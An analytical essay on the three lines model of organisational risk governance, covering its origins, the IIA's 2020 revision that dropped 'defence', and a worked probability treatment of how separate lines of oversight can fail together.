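# Correlated failure in the three lines model and the trouble with calling the lines "defences"

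## The three lines model and the idea of layered protection

The three lines model divides responsibility for risk inside an organisation. The first line is the managers who run the business, who take the risks and answer for them. The second line is specialists in risk management and compliance, who advise, monitor and challenge those managers. The third line is internal audit, a department that examines how well the rest of the organisation manages risk. The governing body, usually a board of directors, oversees all three lines, delegates the running of the business to management and receives internal audit's reports. Most large banks and insurers use the model, as do many companies outside finance. Until 2020 it was usually called the "three lines of defence".

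The old name, "three lines of defence", implies that a danger that gets past one line still has to get past two more. How reassuring this is depends on whether the lines tend to miss the same things, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

### One decision, followed through the lines

Suppose a bank's energy desk wants to sell ten-year electricity contracts to factories. Market prices are available for only the next three years, so for the other seven the desk relies on a pricing model its analysts built from past prices. The contracts look profitable, but if the model is wrong, the bank could lose a great deal of money.

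The traders and their managers own this risk. *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) puts trading, sales and client relationships in the first line, because people who handle transactions every day know where the process is weak and can warn of problems early. So the desk writes the proposal, explains how it will hedge, checks its own trades and reports trouble up through the head of trading.

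The risk department then estimates how much the bank could lose and proposes a limit. Model validators test the pricing model, compliance officers check the sales rules, and back-office staff, whom Arndorfer and Minto also count in the second line, monitor the resulting trades. Firms disagree about how deeply these specialists should be involved. Zhivitskaya (2015), in *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis*, a doctoral thesis based on interviews and fieldwork in London financial firms, found that some people want risk staff to help approve each significant transaction, while others want them to stand back and oversee, much as auditors do. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body and the model's main sponsor, holds that the desk's managers keep responsibility for the risk in either case.

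Internal auditors may ask whether the desk stayed within its limit, or whether the validators had the skill and data to test a seven-year extrapolation, but they do not approve the product. *Governance of risk*, British guidance from the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, includes new products in their scope. The auditors provide assurance, a statement intended to raise confidence that risks and controls are in order. To keep that statement credible, the IIA wants auditors to stay out of management decisions and not give assurance on anything they have recently run themselves.

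The board sets how much risk the bank will bear overall and would not normally vote on a single product. It hears about the electricity contracts, if at all, from management, the risk department and internal audit. The IIA's current text warns against reading the numbering of the lines as a sequence. All the roles operate at the same time, and the risk department keeps monitoring the contracts for as long as the desk holds them.

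### Reporting lines, pay and information

Internal audit has the clearest separation from management. Under the IIA's scheme, the governing body hires and fires the head of audit, approves the audit plan and its resources, and meets the head of audit without managers present. The head of audit may also report to a senior manager, but only for administrative purposes.

Risk and compliance staff are in a more awkward position because they work for management but, in large financial firms, commonly also report to the board's risk committee, while audit reports to the audit committee. At one firm Zhivitskaya observed in 2012, the chief risk officer had once reported only to the head of a business. After the financial crisis he reported to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee, which also had a say in his pay. Across industries, a direct line to the board is less common. The IIA's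 *Collaboration Without Compromise* reports a late-2025 survey in which 1,814 respondents worked at organisations with a separate risk function. Of these, 35% said it reported primarily to a chief risk officer, 20% to the chief executive, and only 12% to the board, an audit committee or a risk committee. The IIA considers second-line staff "never fully independent" of management, whatever their reporting lines.

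The same firm pays all three lines, though not always on the same terms. At an insurer in Zhivitskaya's study, first- and second-line staff received bonuses based on their own performance and the company's results, often in equal parts. Auditors' bonuses depended only on personal performance, so that they would not lose money by reporting a costly problem. A new chief risk officer decided that risk staff faced the same conflict and moved them to the auditors' terms. One senior employee thought this was a mistake. He argued that good challenge improves the company's returns, so the people who provide it should share in them.

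The lines may also rely on the same information. The energy desk creates most of the records about its contracts, including the trades, the valuations and the pricing model, and the risk department works largely from those. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) proposes that AI companies adopt the model and repeats Zhivitskaya's warning that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Auditors have a right of access to any people and data they need, but they may also draw on other reviewers' work. In the IIA's 2025 survey, about four in ten respondents with a separate risk function said that it shared methods and risk registers (lists of known risks) with internal audit. Directors are furthest from the desk, and those Zhivitskaya interviewed depended on information that came almost entirely from inside the firm.

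### Where the model came from and who uses it

Nobody knows who invented the three lines model. Schuett lists theories of a military, a sporting and a quality-control origin. *The Three Lines of Defence*, published by Actuaries Digital, calls the military origin probable and notes that team sports also arrange players in rows for opponents to get past. Turner (2022), in *Three lines of defence*, rejects the military and sporting theories but offers no alternative. When Zhivitskaya searched the web for the phrase, the results from before 2003 were mostly about immunology and warfare.

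The idea behind the three lines model is older than its name. In 1999 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, called for four kinds of oversight: by the board, by people outside the daily running of a business, by direct line managers, and by independent risk and audit functions. It did not call them lines. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the British regulator, used the term in 2003, when it observed that a number of firms had adopted a "three lines of defence" approach in which business managers, risk functions and internal audit each reported to different executives. The observation apparently comes from a July 2003 report, which Louise Pryor says the FSA based on discussions with 22 firms. Firms were therefore using the model before the regulator asked for it. Schuett names a 2003 paper by Roman Kräussl as another candidate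 for the first mention, but Zhivitskaya points out that Kräussl's "lines of defense" were market discipline, regulation and the surveillance of the financial system as a whole.

The term spread slowly at first. The chair of a risk committee at a major financial institution, who had by then spent twelve or thirteen years in banking, told Zhivitskaya: "I didn't actually hear much about it until 2007 or 2008". After the 2008 crisis, supervisors wanted stronger boards and risk departments, and the model was already available. The model became a key part of the Basel Committee's 2011 principles for operational risk, according to the trade-press article *Three lines of defence model comes under attack*, in which risk managers were already complaining that it was too formalised. The FSA wrote in 2010 that it had "long stressed" the need for independent risk oversight as a second line of defence,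 but Zhivitskaya found no earlier mention of risk oversight in its public documents.

The version that most practitioners know comes from the IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (January 2013). The IIA adapted its diagram from guidance by European federations of auditors and risk managers, so the scheme was already in circulation. The paper distinguished functions that own risks, functions that oversee them and functions that provide independent assurance, and it recommended all three to every organisation, whatever its size. It briefly justified having more than one line on the grounds that a single line might be enough in a perfect world but often proves inadequate in practice. The IIA revised the text in 2020 and dropped "defence" from the title.

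Surveys suggest that about three in four organisations follow the model. The best-known figure, 75%, comes from a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, which Huibers (2015) reports in detail in *Combined Assurance*. That percentage covers only the 9,093 people who answered the question and knew the model. A fifth of the 11,255 who answered did not know it, and including them lowers the share to roughly 61%. The 75% also includes 13% who said that the boundary between the second and third lines was unclear at their organisation, and 6% who said that internal audit counted as part of the second line. Only 56% described the arrangement that the IIA recommends.

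Adoption of the three lines model looks higher in German-speaking Europe than worldwide. Bantleon and colleagues (2020), in *Coordination challenges in implementing the three lines of defense model*, surveyed 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. According to Schuett's summary, 88% had implemented the model, including 96% of those at financial institutions. In the IIA's survey of late 2025, 72% of 3,235 audit and risk professionals worldwide reported that the model was in use, and 32% of those who answered a related question said that their head of audit oversaw or held some second-line duties. These respondents belong largely to the profession whose institute promotes the model, which may raise the figures. Adoption also doesn't show that the model works, and Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, call its effectiveness "untested".

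### Layers, holes and two kinds of independence

Many people who use the model think of the lines as layers. A layer here is any person, function or device whose job is to stop or catch a failure that others have let through. Arndorfer and Minto, for example, write that the second line becomes important when first-line controls are ineffective or absent. Actuaries Digital says more loosely that if one line fails, one hopes another will deal with the danger.

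The best-known picture of layered protection is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error. Each slice of cheese stands for a layer, and each hole for a weakness in it. The holes are in different places, so one slice stops most hazards that another lets through. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. In the bank, the desk's faulty pricing model is one hole, and a validator too busy to test it properly is another.

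Engineers have a related principle called defence in depth, which is to use several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. A nuclear reactor has metal cladding around the fuel, a steel vessel around the core and a containment building around the vessel, and each can hold back radioactive material if the barrier inside it fails. The designers have to assume that any one protection may fail, and make sure that whatever breaks it, such as a flood or a loss of power, does not break the rest.

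The word "independent" has two meanings here, and much of the argument about the three lines depends on the difference. Layers are organisationally independent if they have separate reporting lines, appointment and pay. They fail independently if a problem missed by one layer is no more likely to be missed by another. If three layers each miss one problem in ten and fail independently, one problem in a thousand gets past all three. If all three miss the same tenth of problems, one in ten gets through, and the extra layers have added nothing. Most real cases presumably lie between these two. Failure is correlated when layers miss the same problem together more often than they would if they failed independently. A single condition that weakens several layers at once is called a common cause.

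A firm's departments can be organisationally independent and still fail together. Say the bank's validators have their own boss and bonus scheme, but they test the pricing model on the same calm years of electricity prices that the desk's analysts used to build it. The auditors then confirm that the validators followed the procedure. All three departments have behaved properly but missed the same error, and the price data is the common cause. Conversely, two colleagues who share a manager may catch each other's mistakes quite reliably if they use different data and methods.

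### The dispute

Critics of the model hold that its lines share causes of failure, so a firm with three lines has much less protection than three independent ones would give. They first point to weaknesses in each line, four of which Schuett summarises from Arndorfer and Minto: incentives that favour profit over caution in the first line, a second line too close to the profit-seekers, second-line staff without the expertise to challenge them, and internal auditors who may not know enough. These weaknesses alone do not establish correlated failure, since three weak lines could still miss different things. The critics also claim that pay, information and culture weaken the lines together. Some add that the model makes matters worse by reassuring people. A British parliamentary commission on banking standards, which Zhivitskaya quotes, wrote in 2013 of a "wholly misplaced sense of security".

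Defenders reply that the model allocates roles well and that the trouble starts when firms implement it badly. Oliver Wyman (2015), a consultancy that advises on such matters, says the principles make sense and the real issue is consistent and rigorous implementation. Turner points to Citigroup, which a US regulator fined $400 million after finding, among other things, no clear definition of roles and responsibilities, and asks how anyone could expect the model to work there. Few defenders claim much more for the model. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors' *Risk management and internal audit* concedes that it cannot guarantee success, especially where the lines do not challenge one another. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from a standards body for financial markets, calls it "a force for good" but also blames it for siloed knowledge and disputed accountability. One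 risk committee chair told Zhivitskaya that it was "probably the least worst" model available.

Critics and defenders of the model can cite the same failures. The parliamentary commission found that the lines in British banks had blurred, and that front-line staff, whose pay depended on revenue, had higher standing than the people in risk, compliance and audit. A critic can see this as a common cause that weakened every line. A defender can answer that those banks never really had three lines, which fits the commission's own remedy of separating them and giving each distinct authority. Firms that did separate their lines carefully would provide a test of the two views. If the defenders are right, one line in such a firm should usually catch what another misses, whereas if the critics are right, the lines should still miss the same problems more often than chance would predict.

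## What "defence" meant in the model and why it was removed

Unless someone promised barriers, the model can't be faulted for protecting a firm much less than three barriers would. The IIA, the model's main sponsor, has published several versions of it since 2013. These show what the IIA meant by "defence", what it gave up in 2020, and whether it dropped the word because lines can fail together.

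### What the IIA promised in 2013

The IIA's 2013 position paper is mostly about dividing up work. Companies had taken on auditors, risk specialists, compliance officers, quality inspectors and fraud investigators, and the IIA worried that these teams would miss some risks and check others twice. It wrote that in the worst cases the teams would do little but argue about whose job a task was. The IIA's Dutch branch presents the paper as an answer to an "ongoing battle of finger-pointing".

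The IIA used "defense" throughout the paper without explaining it. Apart from a brief remark that a single line often proves inadequate, readers have to infer the meaning from each line's tasks. In the first line, managers design and run controls, which are procedures that keep a risk within bounds. The second line makes sure that those controls are "properly designed, in place, and operating as intended". In the third, auditors assess how well the first two lines work.

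So the later lines mostly check the earlier ones rather than stopping dangers themselves, which makes them less like a row of barriers than the word "defence" suggested. If a risk officer reviews the energy desk's hedging procedure and misses a fault in it, the bank is as exposed as it was before the review, and its staff are probably less worried about the risk. There are exceptions, such as a risk limit that blocks a trade outright.

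The IIA described the second line's independence as "limited" and warned boards that risk and compliance staff "cannot offer truly independent analyses", because they work for management and may help to build the controls they monitor. Only internal audit had the highest level of independence available inside an organisation.

The IIA was firmer about keeping the lines apart. It wrote that risk management is normally strongest with three separate and clearly identified lines, and that these should be combined only in exceptional situations, mainly in small organisations. It also wanted the lines to share information and coordinate, as long as this did not make them less effective, but it gave no test for when coordination would do so.

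### Three ideas in one word

Critics of the word "defence" object to it for different reasons. Some dislike the implication that risk is an enemy to repel. A bank makes money by taking risks at the right price, and a risk department that saw the ten-year electricity contracts purely as a threat would reject them even if they were a good bargain.

The word "defence" also suggests a series of barriers, and correlated failure is a problem only for that idea. Seeing risk as an opportunity rather than an enemy does not change whether the risk department misses what the desk missed.

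Finally, the word "defence" can make colleagues see each other as opponents. Military lines of defence all face an enemy outside. In a firm, the risk department routinely examines proposals from the business, and traders may come to feel that they are the threat the firm is defending against.

### The revision of 2019 and 2020

The IIA announced a review of the model in December 2018. Naohiro Mouri, speaking for the institute, said that "risk goes beyond defense" and that uncertainty also creates opportunities, according to the trade site Corporate Compliance Insights. A consultation document followed in June 2019. The IIA still praised the old model as simple and easy to communicate (Hoefer, Cooke and Curry, 2020, *Three Lines of Defense*), but complained that it "suggests rigid structures" (Kutler, 2019, *Comments Invited on Three Lines of Defense Update*).

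The consultation document also relaxed the separation between the lines. It allowed "overlapping and complementary roles" and let internal auditors help develop a firm's risk management, provided everyone understood the arrangement. Radical Compliance's *IIA Proposes Three Lines Update* (2019) said "purists" would call this a "big no-no".

More than 2,000 practitioners commented, and in July 2020 the IIA published the new model without "defense" in its name. In its press release, the IIA (2020) explained that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves. That December, the IIA wrote in *The Three Lines Model* that "perhaps the most important reason" for the review was that "third line of defense" had become an outmoded description of internal audit. The profession's official mission includes advice and insight, and auditors do "more than just stop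 bad things from happening".

The IIA then listed criticisms that others had made of the old model:

- Its concept of risk had become dated.
- "Lines" suggested silos and boundaries that nobody could cross, and a sequence from first to second to third.
- The diagram made the board look remote.
- The model boxed auditors in and left them unsure what to do when they took on other duties.
- It seemed too inflexible for small organisations, the public sector and unregulated firms.

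These complaints are about narrowness, rigidity and silos. None is about lines missing the same problem because they share incentives or information, although Arndorfer and Minto had published their criticisms of the model in banks five years earlier. The IIA may have regarded such failures as a matter of implementation. It represents internal auditors, and its main reason for dropping "defence" concerned their standing, so the change of name is poor evidence for or against the lines working as barriers.

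In its July 2020 revision, the IIA dropped the idea of risk as an enemy. It asked organisations to consider how risk management creates value, as well as "matters of 'defense'", with the word now in quotation marks. It also moved away from treating the lines as opponents and wrote instead of communication, cooperation and collaboration, though "challenge" remained among the second line's tasks.

The IIA only partly abandoned the idea of barriers. It denied that the lines form a sequence and dropped its 2013 remark that a single line is inadequate. The closest thing to a replacement is the December paper's argument that boards need independent confirmation of what managers tell them, because board members meet a few times a year and depend on managers for news, and human beings "can be untrustworthy, biased, and egocentric". This supports having a second source of information more than a second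 barrier. Shared blind spots undermine a second source just as badly, because an auditor who relies on the managers' records may simply repeat the managers' view to the board.

### Roles that one person can combine

In a footnote to the July 2020 text, the IIA explains that the lines mark "a useful differentiation in roles" and are not meant as parts of an organisation's structure. It also warns against reading the numbering as a sequence. The IIA seems to have found the old vocabulary hard to give up. In the December paper, it described the revision as "eliminating the use of 'lines'", one page after listing the language of "three lines" among the things it had kept.

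Rejecting the idea that the lines operate in sequence does nothing about correlated failure, which comes from their shared dependencies. Two smoke alarms on the same electrical circuit operate at the same time, but both stop working if the fuse blows, regardless of which one the smoke would reach first.

The IIA treats the lines as roles, and it allows functions, teams and "even individuals" to hold first- and second-line responsibilities at once. Suppose the head of energy trading also sets the desk's risk limit. The firm can truthfully report that someone performs each role, but anything the head of trading overlooks is missed in both, so the two lines fail together. A board therefore can't work out how many separate checks it has by counting lines.

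There are decent reasons for this flexibility. A charity with a dozen staff cannot afford a risk department, but it still helps to know which of the treasurer's tasks are controls and which are checks on controls. Blending the lines can also improve the work. *The Three Lines Intertwined*, an article in the IIA's magazine *Internal Auditor*, describes staff who test computer controls from inside the operations department, and argues that this builds ownership of risk and makes controls more responsive. Boards that want more separation can have risk and compliance heads report to them directly, and the IIA notes that the law requires this at some regulated financial institutions. The 2020 model covers both those institutions and the charity, although the protection it gives them must be very different.

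### "Never fully independent"

The IIA's statement that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management" mostly repeats the 2013 position in firmer words, so it is a smaller concession than it looks. The December paper gives the reasoning. When risk officers set limits, write policies or design controls, they are "in the kitchen making sausages", and nobody should mistake them for food inspectors. When they only monitor, advise and report, the IIA considers them in effect to be playing third-line roles, though perhaps with less independence than auditors.

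This describes one cause of correlated failure, which is that people review their own work. If the risk department proposed the limit for the electricity contracts, it is badly placed to notice that the limit is based on a poor estimate. But the IIA uses the point to decide who may give the board independent assurance, and does not ask how often the first and second lines miss the same things.

The contrast with internal audit can also mislead, because auditors who are organisationally independent of the desk can still share its belief that electricity prices will stay stable.

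In July 2020 the IIA defined assurance as "independent confirmation and confidence". In the text it restated in September 2024, it dropped the word "independent" and defined assurance as a statement intended to increase stakeholders' confidence. The IIA says it made the change to reflect the glossary of its new auditing standards, and there is no reason to suspect another motive. The old definition had never fitted the paper well, because the IIA also said that managers give "valuable assurance" about their own activities. The text still describes internal audit's assurance as independent. Even so, the new definition is awkward because it is based on the confidence a statement is meant to produce, and critics of the model complain that it produces confidence without protection.

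### Contact, knowledge and shared blind spots

The IIA wrote in 2020 that "independence does not imply isolation". It wanted regular contact between auditors and managers so that audit work would be relevant and "aligned with the strategic and operational needs of the organization". Under one of the model's six principles, alignment among all the roles ensures the "reliability, coherence, and transparency" of the information used to make decisions.

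Information can be coherent without being reliable. If the desk, the risk department and the auditors all work from one risk register, their reports will agree about the risks on it and will all omit any risk that nobody entered. The agreement may even reassure the board, which takes the three matching reports as independent opinions.

The IIA has since put more weight on coordination. In July 2026 it replaced the earlier position papers with a new statement, and its *Statements of Position* page recommends "collaboration, coordination, and reliance among the three lines". *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), by the risk-management software vendor Protecht, finds no material change from the 2020 version, apart from a longer discussion of assurance, advice and overlapping roles.

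The IIA now promotes "integrated assurance", in which audit, risk and compliance teams coordinate their work and give the board a combined picture. The new statement calls this "a more mature form of coordination" but does not require it, as quoted in the IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026). The IIA cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, in which only 9% reported that their organisations had a mature programme and 60% reported that theirs had not started or were at an early stage.

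Companies also press for alignment. The Society for Corporate Governance's *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026), from an association of company secretaries and corporate lawyers, called it "critical" that auditors' risk assessments align, at least generally, with the organisation's own classification of risks. Alignment gives boards reports they can compare, but it also means that auditors start from categories somebody else in the firm drew up, so everyone can easily overlook a danger that fits none of them. The society was also concerned about independence, and warned in the same letter that auditors who take on second-line duties may end up reviewing their own work.

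The counterargument is that checkers who have no contact with the business lack knowledge and so catch very little. Hoefer and colleagues build on Arndorfer and Minto's worry about expertise: second-line staff who lack it become either too deferential or too restrictive, and auditors are often too far from the business to give useful guidance. In an invented example, a bank's energy desk has missed 100 problems. Auditors who have never worked with electricity contracts might find 5 of them, while auditors who have spent months with the desk might find 40. The bank is much better off with the second group, even though they have picked up some of the desk's assumptions and share more of its blind spots.

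Contact between departments can also prevent one kind of joint failure, in which each assumes that another is watching a risk. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) says that shared planning and risk information can help identify such gaps. Some dangers are visible only when departments combine their information. For example, one desk at a bank might sell electricity contracts to factories while another lends to the same factories, with neither aware of the combined exposure.

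The IIA's side has survey evidence, but it is weak on this point. The Internal Audit Foundation's *New Research Highlights Increased Synergy between Internal Audit and Risk Management* (2026) draws on the IIA's survey of late 2025. Roughly 90% of respondents reported benefits from coordination between the second and third lines, most often better coverage of risks (28%) and less duplicated effort (26%). In addition, 80% reported no shared responsibilities that put internal audit's independence at risk. The foundation, which issued the research with an audit firm and a seller of audit software, concludes that concerns about independence "remain theoretical". But respondents cannot report a problem that they and their colleagues all missed. Also, the question about independence was about shared duties, and departments with separate duties can still depend on the same faulty data.

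Much probably depends on what the lines share. An auditor who learns from traders how a contract settles, or gets direct access to the trading system, gains knowledge with little loss of independent judgement. Relying on shared conclusions is riskier, whether that means adopting a rating of which risks matter or accepting the validators' test of the pricing model instead of repeating part of it. Auditors could interview the desk and write their own list of what might go wrong before they open the risk register. The 2020 text sets out carefully who may take decisions and who may give assurance, but it does not distinguish sharing knowledge from sharing conclusions. In Mims's summary of the 2026 statement, the second line supports the first while keeping "sufficient organizational separation" to spot patterns and emerging risks, though how much separation is sufficient remains open.

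### Critics who think little changed

Hoefer and colleagues published their article a month after the IIA dropped "defense", and judged that the main problem "remains unaddressed". They object less to the idea of barriers than to treating the model as a structure. They argue that firms redraw responsibilities or add a fourth line, even though behaviour depends much more on informal norms and peer pressure. Bad conduct can then spread through a firm like a contagion, however the firm is organised. If they are right, culture can make all three lines fail together, and no reporting line can prevent it.

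Their remedy is in tension with that diagnosis. Hoefer, Cooke and Curry want more trust and closer links between the first and second lines, but those links would spread norms as well as knowledge. A risk officer who has lunch with the traders will hear about problems sooner but may also come to see the traders' habits as normal. The three also have a commercial interest. Hoefer is an executive at Starling, which sells software for predicting staff behaviour, and Cooke and Curry advise it. Cooke ran operational risk at HSBC and Curry headed the US agency that supervises national banks, so their account of how firms use the model deserves attention. The article contains no data on whether Starling's tools would do better.

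Richard Anderson, a board chair who publishes as rcarca, is more direct about barriers in *Why the Three Lines Model Solves the Wrong Problem*. He acknowledges that the IIA now stresses coordination and context, "but the underlying metaphor remains one of layered defence". In his account, people soften and reframe warnings as they pass them between departments, so the formal reports that reach the top contain little but reassurance. Challenge comes after managers have settled on their story. The firm is still badly surprised, he says, even though each line does its job competently.

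Anderson calls the model "linear, sequential, and ordered", which the IIA expressly denies in a footnote. Both can be right, because the thousands of firms that use the diagram may not follow the footnote. His larger claim is that most modern failures come from misunderstood reality and not from unclear responsibility. This is harder to accept because he gives no cases. He would keep the model for allocating responsibility and have boards add ways to combine perspectives and pick up weak signals.

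Elena Pykhova, a consultant and trainer in operational risk, complains instead that the lines come to fight each other. In *Three Lines of Defense*, Pykhova (2024) describes risk managers she calls "Diminishers". They often sit on a separate floor, keep their dealings formal and give the business little explanation or support, then criticise the poor work that results. She blames the "defence" approach and reports that firms' policies and practices still contained it four years after the revision. Such hostility could make correlated failure worse, although Pykhova doesn't put it that way. Traders who expect only criticism will presumably volunteer less information, so the risk department will depend even more on the records the desk has to hand over.

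Pykhova's evidence is her professional experience, and the origin of the hostility is uncertain. The IIA gave quarrels between departments as a reason for adopting the model in 2013, so the word "defence" is unlikely to have started them all. Pykhova instead wants risk managers to be approachable and "more commercial" but still willing to be firm, a balance she admits is delicate. In the British banks that the parliamentary commission examined, the commercial side was already too dominant, so friendlier risk managers would have needed a lot of protection.

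### The case for keeping the word

The commission's findings are the best argument for a name that emphasises separation. According to the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, the commission wanted distinct authority for internal control and individual responsibility for particular non-executive directors. People with that kind of authority have to be able to refuse things. A risk officer who blocks a profitable product is easier to overrule if the firm describes the job as "assistance", and the 2020 text says that second-line roles "provide assistance with managing risk". The text also includes challenge in those roles, but an executive can choose to emphasise only the assistance.

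Protecht reports that some financial regulators still use the term "three lines of defence", as the Basel Committee did in its 2015 governance principles for banks, while the Reserve Bank of New Zealand adopted the newer name in draft guidance in 2026. A banking supervisor has less reason than the IIA to find "defence" too narrow. Depositors and taxpayers bear some of the losses when a bank fails but get little of the profit when a trade succeeds, so the supervisor cares mainly about preventing harm.

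The old name also commits its users to the testable claim that the second and third lines catch a useful share of what the first line misses. A firm would need evidence of this to show that it has three lines of defence, whereas job descriptions and minutes are enough to show that its staff perform three roles.

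## The arithmetic of layers that fail together

A second or third line is worth having if it catches what the lines before it missed. That can be much harder than catching problems in general, because the problems that slip past the first line are not a random sample. Calculating how much harder requires the lines' miss rates. Nobody has measured these for real firms, so the following example uses invented ones.

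### Independent lines

Suppose that every serious problem reaches all three of the bank's lines, and that one warning is enough to stop it. If each line misses one problem in ten and they fail independently, the miss rates simply multiply:

P(all three miss) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Ten such layers would miss only one problem in ten billion. Dung and Mai (2025) make this calculation for AI safety techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*.

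Any error in the calculation comes from the figure used for the risk department. The department misses a tenth of all problems, but the calculation should use the share it misses of the problems the desk missed. The two shares are equal only if the desk and the department fail independently.

### Two lines with a correlation

For two lines, one extra number is enough to describe the dependence:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

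Here p₁ and p₂ are the two lines' miss rates, and p₁p₂ is the chance that both miss a problem if they are independent. The correlation, r, is zero if the misses are unrelated, 1 if the lines miss exactly the same problems, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The square root converts r into a change in probability. It is the product of the two lines' standard deviations. If a line scores 1 for each problem it misses and 0 for each it catches, the standard deviation of its scores, a measure of how much they vary, is √(p(1−p)). At a miss rate of 10% this is 0.3 for each line, so the square root is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

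With a correlation of 0.44, about 5% of problems get past both lines (0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09), five times the figure for independent lines. The risk department still misses only a tenth of all problems, but it now misses about half of those the desk missed.

With three lines, pairwise correlations are not enough, because two firms can have the same correlation between every pair of lines and still differ in how often all three miss a problem. It is more useful to ask why separate checkers would miss the same things.

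### Why separate checkers fail together

This question also arose in software. Designers of critical systems such as flight controls proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote, in the hope that the versions would fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that keeping the teams apart does not make the versions fail independently.

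Their argument carries over to any set of layers. Let θ be the chance that a layer misses a problem in a given situation.

1. Within one situation the layers work separately, so all n of them miss with probability θ × θ × … × θ, or θⁿ.
2. Situations differ, so the overall chance is the average of θⁿ, weighted by how often each situation arises. Statisticians write this as E[θⁿ].
3. Anyone who assumes independence takes the average miss rate first and then multiplies, which gives (E[θ])ⁿ.

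E[θⁿ] is never smaller than (E[θ])ⁿ, because the curve of θⁿ bends upwards, so the situations with a high θ raise the average by more than those with a low θ reduce it. For two layers, the gap is the variance of θ:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The gap is zero only if θ is the same in every situation. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of tosses rather than 25%.

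*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this work, explains the result intuitively. If one version fails, the task was probably difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

The derivation holds even if the layers don't share a boss, talk to each other or copy each other's work, so organisational independence cannot guarantee independent failure, however strictly a firm enforces it. It also holds without a bad culture, because differences in difficulty are enough to make θ vary. A seven-year extrapolation of electricity prices, for example, is harder to check than a three-year market quote. Some correlation is therefore almost certain even in a well-run firm with carefully separated lines, and finding it would not prove the critics right. Their argument requires θ to vary a lot, and for reasons such as pay, information and culture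 rather than the difficulty of the work.

### The effect of a bad culture

Now suppose that a tenth of the bank's serious problems arise where the culture is bad, where only revenue counts and people in every line have learned not to ask awkward questions. Each line misses 70% of these problems but only 3.33% of the rest. Its average miss rate is still 10% (0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 3.33%), so anyone who assessed the lines one at a time would see no change.

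The chance that all three miss a problem is now

E[θ³] = 0.1 × 0.7³ + 0.9 × 0.0333³ ≈ 0.034

or about 3.4%, which is 34 times the figure for independent lines. The variance of θ is 0.04, and dividing it by 0.09 gives the correlation of 0.44 between any two lines. The table applies this to 10,000 serious problems:

| Number of lines | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with the bad culture | Share the newest line misses of what reached it, with the bad culture |
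|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 500 | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 343 | 69% |
| 4 | 1 | 240 | 70% |

Each line filters out the problems that a healthy culture makes easy to catch. The bad culture accounts for 700 of the 1,000 problems that get past the desk, and for 490 of the 500 that also get past the risk department. Almost all the problems that reach the auditors are therefore of the kind they miss 70% of the time. A fourth line of the same kind would also miss about 70%, so it would stop only 103 of the 343 problems the auditors miss. The bank would need thirteen such lines to match three independent ones.

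Eckhardt and Lee found a similar effect in one of their hypothetical cases, in which every version handled about 99% of inputs correctly. If the versions failed independently, five voting together would fail less than once in a billion runs. When some inputs were harder for all versions, the system needed seventeen to be as reliable. High average reliability therefore does not protect against correlated failure, which depends on how unevenly failures are spread across inputs.

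Some assessors know that independence is doubtful and try to compensate. Littlewood and Povyakalo describe an informal way of doing this in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*. The assessor gives each channel a pessimistic failure rate, multiplies the rates anyway, and hopes that the pessimism covers the dependence. At the bank, doubling each line's miss rate to 20% gives a joint figure of 0.8%, still less than a quarter of the true one. To match the true figure, the assessor would have to assume that every line missed about a third of all problems.

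All of this assumes that one warning is enough. If the board acts only when at least two of the three lines object, the bank misses 8.1% of problems, not much better than the 10% it would miss with a single line. In the bad culture, it misses 78% under this rule and 70% with a single line, because when each line is more likely to miss a problem than catch it, a majority is even more likely to miss it. Going from three lines to five, still with a majority vote, would make the overall figure slightly worse, at 8.4%. Eckhardt and Lee proved for software that where more than half of the versions tend to fail, adding versions to the vote makes failure more likely.

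### Shared causes that more layers cannot remove

In the bad culture, each line still has a 30% chance of speaking up, so every added line helps a little. With other common causes, adding lines doesn't help at all. If the desk never records a side agreement with a customer, and all the other lines work only from the desk's records, they will all miss it.

Reliability engineers have a simple way of handling this, called the beta-factor model. They take each component's total failure rate, Q, and assume that a fixed share of it, β, comes from events that disable every component at once. The remaining failures are independent. For n layers, the chance that all fail is then roughly

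βQ + ((1−β)Q)ⁿ

Suppose again that each line misses 10% of problems, and that a fifth of those misses come from gaps in the shared records. Two lines together miss about 2.6% of problems, three miss 2.05%, and four miss 2.004%. Adding more lines cannot bring the rate below βQ, or 2%, but adding an independent source of records might.

*Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989), a manual prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that the beta-factor model was the first that risk analysts applied to common causes, and that it remained popular because it needs so little data. The model is crude, though, and overstates joint failure because common causes at nuclear plants do not always disable every redundant component. The manual says the results are sometimes reasonably accurate for up to three or four components and generally too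 pessimistic beyond that.

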